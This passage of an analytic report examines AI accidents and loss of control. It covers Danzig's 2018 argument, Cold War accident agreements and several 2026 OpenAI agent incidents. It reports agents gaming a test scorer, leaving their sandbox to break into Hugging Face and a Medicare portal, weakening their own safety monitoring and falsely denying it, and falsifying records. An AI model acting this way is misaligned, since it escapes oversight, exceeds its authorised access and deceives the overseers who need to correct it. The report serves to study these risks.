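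Several of these answers conflict. Publishing the system's code would help persuade rivals that the system was for repairs and let small companies use it, but it would also remove every barrier to copying. DARPA nevertheless had the finalists in its contest release their systems as open-source software. Keeping the model on guarded computers makes theft harder, but it also makes the programme look more like a weapon and lets fewer people use it for defence. A thorough red-team exercise takes time, and Danzig thinks the advantage of being first in this field fades quickly.

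The same answer to the first question can support opposite decisions. If China could copy the system in six months, the United States would soon face the same tool, which is a reason not to build it. But a country that close may be about to build one anyway, which is a reason to build it first and start repairing. To choose, the agency has to judge whether China would build the system without American work, and none of the six questions covers that. Matheny pointed out a similar gap in Heilmeier's list, which omits whether the work would get done otherwise.

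The six questions also leave out malfunction, which is a stranger omission in a report about accidents. They mostly concern what other people might do with a technology or think about it. A manager could answer them all well and never consider that the system might crash a working power station while testing its software. The checklist therefore has some of the bias towards malice that Danzig criticises in military planners.

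It also doesn't include a way to weigh the answers. If there is a 10 per cent chance of theft, and theft would replace the benefit with a loss, the programme is worth building as long as the loss would be less than nine times the benefit. But a stolen flaw-finder could cause anything from modest damage to a national emergency, so reasonable people could disagree about whether the loss would be below that threshold.

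### Whether the questions stopped anything

Matheny said in The Cipher Brief's *Getting the Intelligence Edge with High Risk High Payoff Research* that IARPA asked its managers whether they would regret inventing something that later leaked. He did not name a programme that IARPA had dropped or redesigned because of that question, and there seems to be no public example.

IARPA was willing to stop paying for research. Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017) reports that the agency reviewed contracts every six months to decide whether to continue them. Matheny told the United States Studies Centre that IARPA ended work early when it was not achieving its goals, but that test would not have stopped a dangerous programme that succeeded.

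The agency's reviews of secrecy had a more visible effect. Matheny told Eaves (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that IARPA assessed how adversaries could use each technology and then decided whether to classify the research. It usually kept the work open. Research on detecting disease outbreaks was an easy case, because influenza cannot use published findings to evade detection. In other cases the United States relied on a technology more than its rivals did, and so gained more from open work on making it resilient. That reasoning would favour publishing the flaw-finder.

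The questions may have been useful even if no programme was cancelled, because managers who knew they would have to answer them may have redesigned a proposal or decided not to make it. It is unclear whether managers still have to answer Matheny's questions. IARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the Heilmeier questions as compulsory for anyone proposing a programme. IARPA (2026) announced five AI programmes in April under a framework for delivering technology to the intelligence agencies faster, which leaves less time for Matheny's sort of review.

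### What Cold War agreements achieved

A checklist can restrain only the government that uses it, so Danzig wants the United States to plan with China and Russia for the consequences of a mistake, as it did with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy, which funded his report, later recommended a $400,352 grant to CNAS so that he could present the report's ideas to American officials and to national security leaders abroad.

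During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct teleprinter link the following year. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

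In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to maintain their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each also promised to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The agreement did not provide for inspections, but each side had a strong interest in keeping this promise, because silence after an accident could look like the start of an attack.

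A 1972 agreement dealt with accidents at sea, where American and Soviet warships had been harassing and sometimes hitting each other. John Warner, one of Danzig's predecessors as Navy secretary, signed it in Moscow. It banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and required standard signals and yearly meetings between the two navies to review recent incidents. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union.

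The naval agreement is probably the best evidence for Danzig's argument, because incidents at sea were frequent enough for officers to notice a change. Nobody can say how many nuclear crises the other arrangements prevented. Those arrangements could also fail when a government did not pass information to its own forces. In January 1995, Norway notified Russia before launching a scientific rocket, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. The crews reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on.

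Rivals also shared some safety technology. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, publicly described the coded locks that the United States was fitting to its nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would fit them too. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, but it is hard to know whether the speech influenced that. From 1991 the United States paid for secure railway wagons, storage containers and other equipment to protect former Soviet weapons. This is a poor guide to dealing with China, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and its successors needed the money.

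### Why software is harder to check

Satellites could count missile silos, and from 1988 American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases. But a computer that runs an air defence AI can look exactly like one that handles payroll. Its owner can change the program minutes after an inspector leaves and keep another copy elsewhere. To find out how the system would behave in battle, the inspector would need to examine the software, and might then copy it or learn how to defeat it.

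Matheny told Eaves that he doubted treaties restricting the movement of materials or information could control biotechnology, cyber weapons or AI. All three rely on knowledge and equipment that people also need for legitimate work, so they have no distinctive signature. He wanted better ways to prevent and monitor accidents instead. IARPA was funding experiments in real laboratories on how to make scientists more willing to report a colleague who handles germs unsafely. One purpose was to make foreign scientists more likely to speak up. That could reveal accidents their governments would prefer to hide, though anyone who reported one from a secret weapons laboratory would be taking a great risk.

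By 2023, Matheny had identified advanced chips as a promising physical point of control. He told the United States Studies Centre that the large AI models of the time needed these chips, that the supply chain for them was very narrow, and that companies renting them out could check who was using them and for what. Large data centres are also hard to hide. But counting chips does not show what they are computing, and a finished model needs far fewer chips to run than to train.

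An agreement about hacking shows how hard it is to tell whether a rival has kept its word. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would use hacking to steal business secrets for commercial gain. The security firm FireEye found that break-ins by China-based groups fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline had started a year before the promise, and some of the hackers may have become harder to detect. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

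Lawfare expects international rules for national security AI to be more like these contested cyber norms than like nuclear arms control. More countries would also have to take part. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that new military technologies are spreading to more states, which undermines theories of stability that assume two rivals.

Countries can agree to report accidents more easily than they can agree to limit weapons, because nobody has to count weapons. Reporting works best when an accident could be mistaken for an attack, since the country responsible then has a reason to explain itself quickly. An attacker could also claim that its attack was an accident. A country could make its claim more credible by sending the victim whatever it needs to stop the damage, such as a computer worm's code and instructions for removing it, which an attacker would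 be reluctant to do.

The United States and Russia created a channel for cyber incidents in 2013, using the centres that already exchanged notices about missiles. Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Stolen emails kept appearing until the vote, which suggests that such a link is more useful for explaining mistakes than for stopping deliberate acts.

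### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November that year, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was modest, since neither government had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles, and it included no way to verify compliance.

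By Danzig's reasoning, the promise also covers the wrong part of the process, because it leaves out the computers that warn a president of incoming missiles. NTI (2025), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports a similar concern among its science advisers, who thought a human in the loop might be necessary for nuclear security but not sufficient. A more useful promise would cover warning systems. For example, both countries could agree not to treat an AI's alert as an attack until a separate sensor had confirmed it.

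The United States and China have also had trouble talking in a crisis. Soviet leaders read the messages that came over the teleprinter, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The two defence ministries had set up a telephone link in 2008.

US-China relations showed some friendlier signs in 2025. After Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, the Chinese government's account listed AI among the areas where the two countries could cooperate. Days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he and China's defence minister had agreed to set up military channels to defuse problems. Those channels could carry news of an accident with an AI weapon, although that was not their stated purpose.

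Neither the United States nor China has been keen on wider agreements. Both stayed out in February 2026, when 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain signed a declaration on military AI that affirmed human responsibility for weapons using it. They were also absent when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the document sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

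The promise of alerts is close to Danzig's idea of agreed reporting, and it is needed. Australia's government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into a public health data portal in June. But the promise sets no deadline, so a company could take just as long next time and still say it had kept it. The Paris Call also leaves out the two governments whose military accidents Danzig worried about most.

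### The danger of helping a rival

Teaching a rival to make a weapon safer may encourage it to deploy the weapon sooner. Stafford and colleagues' model of a race produced this result when the rivals were not very hostile. Sharing safety methods can also reveal how a country's own weapons work. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began technical exchanges in the 1990s, including some on protecting nuclear material, but these ended amid allegations that China had stolen American warhead designs.

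Whether sharing safety methods reduces accidents depends partly on how long the rival would otherwise have waited to use its system. Suppose the system has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in each year of use, and American methods would halve that. With help, the rival uses the system for all of the next ten years, and the expected number of accidents is 0.10. Without help, it might use the system for six of those years, and the expected number would be 0.12, so sharing is slightly safer. If it would have waited until the last two years, the expected number would be only 0.04, so sharing leads to more accidents. These figures are invented, and they leave out any military advantage the rival gains from the extra years of use.

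Danzig's proposal is therefore easiest to defend when a rival already has the weapon or is determined to deploy it soon, and when the shared method restricts the weapon without making it more effective. A coded lock does not make a missile more accurate, and McNaughton could recommend locks to the Soviet Union without explaining how to defeat an American one. Accident reports can often meet the same standard if their writers remove the details of the weapon. Methods that make an AI system follow orders more reliably are much harder to share on these terms, because an officer would want that reliability in an attack as much as in an emergency.

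## OpenAI's agents in 2026: loss of control at a company

Even the companies that build AI models cannot yet make them follow orders reliably. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. (An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps.) Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this. OpenAI realised what had happened nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

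The break-in is the clearest recent test of Danzig's forecast, partly because so much about it is public. OpenAI and outside investigators published their findings within seven weeks, far faster than Central Command did after the USS *Gettysburg* shootdown.

### From a note to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. Each task specifies a flaw in a program, which the agent has to use to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline, but gave them access to an internal server so they could install the software packages they needed.

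The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | An agent leaves a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. Others find the notes and add their own. Some agents reach the internet. | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access. |
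| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of the server. | A security alarm goes off. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the server. | OpenAI rebuilds it, which happens to erase the messages, and restarts the tests. |
| 8–11 July | Agents set up a new message board, reach the internet again, find Hugging Face login credentials there and run commands on its servers. | OpenAI does not notice. |
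| 12–13 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers. | Hugging Face locks them out. |
| 16–17 July | Agents are now attacking OpenAI's own network. | Hugging Face announces a break-in. OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its data is affected. |
| 19–21 July | Agents take control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. | An alarm goes off. OpenAI stops the tests, connects its agents to the break-in, and tells Hugging Face and then the public. |

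The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, along with a limited amount of other private data. They got from the first server to administrator-level access elsewhere in less than 13 hours. On the way, they took over an application that another organisation was running on a rented cloud computer and used it as a base. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

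### What the agents were after

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI for six days, with a colleague from the research group Redwood Research. They analysed the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's own report gave no number, but the company confirmed METR's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

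Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. But OpenAI's models had at some point produced the right answer to 700 of the 898 tasks, or 78 per cent, so either the estimate is too high or models had already been getting some answers in ways the designers did not intend. The remaining 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

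Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their method as well as their answer, so they spent the following days looking for a way to fool it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to find records of other test runs there. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents looking for solutions online. METR's explanation fits the later stages better, since the agents already had the answers by then. OpenAI's version of the test did not actually check the method, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

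The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised they were acting outside their task. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and one group argued against emailing a real person under false pretences. But over 90 per cent of the agents already on the message board a few hours before the attack took part in it.

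About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. OpenAI later found in its records that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then rewarded the cheating. Unauthorised messages between agents had also increased. The remaining 5 per cent or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use with more safeguards.

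OpenAI chose the period METR investigated, which left out both the first message board in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, although METR reports that it marked every removal that mattered to its conclusions. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. They caught it making mistakes and describing the agents' conduct too charitably, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Danzig had worried about commanders depending on computers in a similar way.

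### The Medicare portal and the monitoring cases

The Australian case was smaller, but OpenAI took far longer to report it. On 18 June an OpenAI research model entered a restricted part of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the agency that runs it 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The public learned of the incident only on 24 September.

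According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), the model had been researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia. Much of the Medicare portal is open to anyone. OpenAI said the model had seen overall health statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking in late September. Neither OpenAI nor the government had evidence that the model reached patients' records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

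Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). Emails and texts show that there were also delays in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

OpenAI disclosed more incidents in the autumn, and by 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In October it also described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

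These two cases don't seem to have harmed any outsiders, but they may be more worrying than the Medicare breach. After July, OpenAI's main remedy was to monitor its agents' written reasoning much more widely. That works only if the agents don't interfere with the monitors and their reasoning reveals what they are doing. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

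### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

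California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's own timeline is good evidence for this. The company knew in late May that an agent had reached the internet without permission, and in June its staff investigated an alarm about the same kind of test. It has acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

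California also says in its lawsuit that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If that figure counts the same kind of event as the 19 published cases, the public had heard about fewer than a quarter of them by mid-October. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with blog posts and public information. It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalties for 80 would total $200,000. That is trivial for such a company, so the order to change its practices could matter much more.

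No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected. It also complained that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These reports support OpenAI's claim that other laboratories had the same problem, but a problem that widespread would also have been easier to foresee.

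### How the cases fit Danzig's categories

The break-in counts as an accident in Danzig's sense, since OpenAI's staff intended no harm and made several errors, such as restarting the tests before they understood what the agents had been doing. But very little malfunctioned, and the agents were alarmingly good at what they did. The accident looked exactly like an attack to Hugging Face. Danzig's report had imagined this kind of confusion occurring in 2025. OpenAI itself did not know for several days that its agents were responsible, and was asking Hugging Face for information. That delay was tolerable between two companies but might not be between two governments in a crisis.

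The message board, which OpenAI had not designed, is the best example of an emergent effect. METR thinks the agents achieved some things that none of them could have achieved alone, even with much more time. Some agents ruined their own chances of completing a task to run an experiment for the others. These agents gave one another assignments, whereas the trading programs in the 2010 flash crash only reacted to the market. OpenAI suspects the agents were applying teamwork that it had taught them in other exercises.

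Sabotage fits less well, because no person turned the agents against OpenAI. The agents did take over OpenAI's computers, and about 7 per cent of the records METR studied contained small falsifications by the agents, but calling that sabotage requires treating a program as an insider. The episode did expose a weakness that human saboteurs could use, because agents that follow instructions from strangers on a message board would presumably follow a hostile stranger's too.

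The harm to outsiders fits Danzig's argument well, though in 2018 he worried mainly about other countries' accidents reaching the United States. Here, an American company's agents entered an Australian government system. Having better AI would not have protected Australia from OpenAI's mistake, but a more secure portal might have. The known damage was modest in both cases.

Human supervision failed mainly because information did not reach the right people, rather than from the lack of time and independent information that Danzig expected. OpenAI's staff had more than six weeks between the first sighting of the message board and the break-in, and the June alarm came from a separate security tool. But when the server crashed in July, the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Time became short only once the attack was under way, and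 by then nobody at OpenAI was watching. The attack lost momentum on 12 July because many agents, including its main coordinators, suddenly stopped running, for reasons METR could not determine.

OpenAI's record on reporting is mixed. It was fast after the July alarm, telling Hugging Face within about a day and the public a day later. But it did not tell Australia about a June incident until September.

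In other ways, these cases fall outside Danzig's subject. OpenAI is a private company, and no rival military was involved. It does compete fiercely, and Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, but the agents escaped during a test meant to measure how dangerous the models were, so a safety measure had created a new danger, as with Sagan's backup bomber.

The agents were also pursuing a goal their operators had not set. OpenAI had asked them to use specified flaws in specified programs, but they set out to defeat a scorer that did not exist in the form they imagined. Danzig's categories do not obviously cover this, because the behaviour was purposeful but nobody intended the harm. AI researchers call it misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers intend. The loss of control was limited, even in the narrower sense AI researchers give the phrase,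 because OpenAI could still shut the agents down once it knew about them.

### Whether these were ordinary security failures

Much of this would be familiar to any computer security team. OpenAI gave many agents the same login to a server that did not keep its users apart. Hugging Face users had left working credentials where anyone could find them. Both the package server and Hugging Face's systems had flaws that their makers did not know about. OpenAI's staff did not pass on early warnings. On this reading, OpenAI ran powerful hacking software without isolating it well enough, and the remedy is better isolation.

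OpenAI's tests after the attack provide some support. The company found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. It also estimated that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it made that estimate already knowing what to look for. Staff also have to act on an alert, and in June they let the run continue.

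Even a 100-fold reduction might not have been enough. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, there would have been about 7 instead of 700, but each important discovery needed only one agent, which could then share it with the rest.

Bad configuration also cannot explain why the agents spent days trying to get out. OpenAI blocked the known routes on 5 and 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to the internet, although their instructions had told them to use only the specified flaw. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found materials the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. In the Medicare case, the model was looking up healthcare costs, not taking a hacking test.

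These were security failures, but the company's own training had produced the intruder. A well-sealed test environment would have contained the agents, and agents that stopped when a task proved impossible would have had no reason to leave. OpenAI says it is working on both. Under its new rules for severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 27 June alert was genuine, so this rule would have stopped the run two weeks before the break-in if someone had classed the alert as severe.

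## What "loss of control" meant before and after 2018

Well before Danzig's 2018 report, researchers had described some of the behavior that OpenAI's agents showed in 2026, and the basic worry about losing control to machines is much older. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), he mentioned losing control to machines only once, and cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

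Danzig deserves credit for foresight only where he went beyond what was already published. Four works from the years just before his report show what a well-read official could have known, and each gives a different explanation of how people might lose control of AI.

### AI safety before the report

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than any person would not necessarily have good aims. Its only aim might be to make paperclips. More money and computers would help it achieve nearly any aim, and being switched off would get in the way. A machine with the wrong aim would therefore have reason to acquire resources and to stop people from changing it. It would also have reason to behave well while it was weak, so that people would give it more freedom, and to act against its owners only when they could no longer stop it. Bostrom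 called this a treacherous turn. In his account, people lose control because the machine is extremely capable and pursues an aim they did not want.

Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman had also modelled a race between teams to build the first such machine. They found that adding teams could make a disaster more likely, as could letting each team know the others' progress. Danzig could therefore have drawn on existing work for the idea that competition erodes safety, though that work dealt with a more extreme setting.

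*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, dealt with much less capable machines. (Amodei now runs Anthropic.) It defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and it used a cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of problem:

- The robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter.
- Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
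- Its owner has time to check only a few of its jobs, so it gets little guidance on the rest.
- It experiments with new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It learned to clean in an office and does something dangerous in a factory.

In most of these cases, people lose control because they gave the robot an incomplete or mistaken description of what they wanted. Covering up the mess is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended job. OpenAI's agents did something very similar when they tried to fool a scorer, so this paper anticipated the reason for their behavior better than Danzig's report did.

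In July 2017 Harvard's Belfer Center published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan had written for IARPA's director, Jason Matheny, whose checklist Danzig later reproduced. Allen and Chan compared AI with nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber weapons and biotechnology. They found that in all four cases governments had to choose between safety and performance, and that safety improved when a government set up an organisation to look after it and funded it properly. In their account, the danger comes mainly from states that compete to field a technology before doing this. They also warned that superintelligent systems might be "a potentially existential threat to humanity" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2017), a hypothesis they called speculative but plausible.

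*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors, came out in February 2018, three months before Danzig's report. It deals with people who use AI to attack others or who subvert someone else's AI. In one scenario, an assassin sends a cleaning robot into a finance ministry, where it tidies up alongside the ministry's own robots until it recognises the minister's face and explodes. The robot does what the assassin wants, and the ministry loses control because it cannot tell this robot from its own.

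That report explicitly left out two subjects: rivals who neglect safety to get ahead, and conflicts that spiral because autonomous weapons react too fast. It described these threats as real and urgent but outside its scope, so Danzig was writing about a gap that specialists had already noticed. Paul Scharre of CNAS, who co-wrote the earlier report, hosted the launch of Danzig's that June.

### What Danzig added

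Danzig's report applied these concerns to the armed forces, compared AI with older technologies, and treated an opponent's accidents as a shared problem. The first two had precedents. Scharre had written for CNAS in 2016 about accidents with autonomous weapons, drawing on Perrow's theory of normal accidents and the Patriot shootdowns. Allen and Chan had already compared AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology for a similar audience.

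Allen and Chan wanted the United States to preserve its technological leadership and, as a separate goal, to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Danzig used the comparison to argue that these goals conflict, because the effort to stay ahead creates some of the risk. This was an uncomfortable argument to make to the Pentagon in 2018, when its strategy depended on staying ahead.

Treating opponents' accidents as a shared problem was the most distinctive of the three. The disasters Bostrom described would also affect everyone, but they required a machine that nobody had built, while Danzig's argument applied to pathogens and computer viruses that already existed. In practice, his argument meant that the United States might need to help Russia and China make fewer mistakes, a point the four earlier works did not stress. Cold War diplomats had thought this way about nuclear weapons, and Danzig extended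 their reasoning to technologies that had no agreements like the nuclear ones.

### What the term means now

In 2018 "loss of control" was still mostly an ordinary phrase. Stix and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works on the dangers of advanced AI and found that most did not use it. In other fields, it can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, a car skidding, or a hospital or factory losing a radioactive source. In American defence documents, it can mean an enemy seizing a weapon, information being stolen, or a mishap in air combat. Danzig used the phrase in a similar, everyday military sense.

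AI researchers have since given "loss of control" a narrower meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses it for scenarios in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and getting control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". For this to happen, the AI must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The report distinguishes these scenarios from the everyday unreliability of current AI.

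The previous edition said only that there was "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out in November 2025 that this left it unclear whether loss of control included cases where recovery was possible but very difficult. The new wording makes clear that it does. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts the definition because it limits the term to catastrophes, which its authors think need a different kind of emergency response.

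The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines loss of control much more broadly. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues note that this could already apply to AI on the market, citing a coding assistant that wiped a company's live database after the user told it to change nothing.

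Writers on national security tend to describe several routes to loss of control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give three in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Companies and armies might come to depend so heavily on AI that people no longer really decide anything. Somebody might deliberately release a powerful agent without safeguards. Or AI might take over AI research and improve faster than its safeguards do. For the last, they imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, ten years of development would take one year. They think people who ran such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

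Their remedy is in tension with Danzig's argument. They expect rival states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, but Danzig lists sabotage among the ways that control is lost. Such threats can influence a government's decision to race. They could also create a new way for an accident to start a conflict, because the owner of a data centre that failed from an ordinary fault might blame a rival.

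Jim Mitre of RAND uses the term without defining it. In Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, he warned that general-purpose AI as capable as people might:

1. suddenly produce a decisive weapon, such as an overwhelming first cyberattack;
2. shift the balance of power between countries;
3. teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons;
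4. act independently, for example by escaping onto the internet;
5. cause instability as countries race to develop it.

The fourth is loss of control as AI researchers use the term, and the fifth is close to Danzig's main argument. Mitre told the senators that the government should have plans ready for a loss of control.

Other recent definitions fall in between. The *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes models that stray so far from their authorised limits that an operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the condition that there is no clear way back, but includes both accidental and deliberate causes, as well as the gradual growth of AI's influence over the economy, culture and government.

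These differences affect what counts. Here is how four of the definitions seem to apply to three cases:

| Definition | A Patriot shoots down a friendly jet | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | People slowly come to depend on AI that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danzig (2018) | Yes | Yes | Not until it does harm |
| EU code of practice | No, it covers only AI models | Yes | Yes, if they can no longer shut it down |
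| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | No, OpenAI could shut the agents down | Treated separately |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Probably not, for the same reason | Yes |

Stix and colleagues suggest treating loss of control as a matter of degree. They call events that are fairly easy to contain "deviation", and events that do great damage but can still be contained "bounded" loss of control. They reserve "strict" loss of control for permanent and extreme outcomes such as human extinction. They draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, an American government threshold for national emergencies adjusted for inflation. Based on the damage known so far, OpenAI's agents would count as a deviation. NotPetya did up to $10 billion of damage, so it would have been well above the threshold if it had been an AI.

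This is a sensible way to stop people arguing about a single yes-or-no definition. The accompanying chart is less helpful. It plots how severe an event is against how hard it is to stop, but Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both. The chart therefore cannot show an event like the spread of Stuxnet, which nobody could recall but did little harm to most of the computers it reached. Its scale from 0 to 100 is also logarithmic, so NotPetya would score about 68 and human extinction 100, even though extinction would do 55,000 times as much damage by their figures.

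### Malfunction, misalignment and dependence

Suppose an air force uses AI to decide which aircraft need repairs. A bug makes the AI misread dates, so it clears aircraft that are overdue for inspection. This malfunction may kill people, but the software does nothing to keep the error going. Mechanics who find the bug can fix it, and a better program would make fewer such mistakes.

Now suppose the developers trained the system by rewarding it for every aircraft its records showed as ready to fly. It might learn to falsify the records. This is misalignment, and a more capable version would be better at falsifying them. If audits lowered its score, the system would also have an incentive to mislead the auditors or disable the audits.

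Finally, suppose the system works perfectly for fifteen years. The people who used to plan repairs retire, and nobody trains replacements. Commanders can still switch the system off, but most of their aircraft would be grounded within weeks. The air force has lost much of its ability to do without the system, even though nothing has malfunctioned and the system has no unwanted goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control, and uses "active" for cases where the AI itself undermines control. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this dependence to reliance on the power grid, which people could turn off only by causing immense harm.

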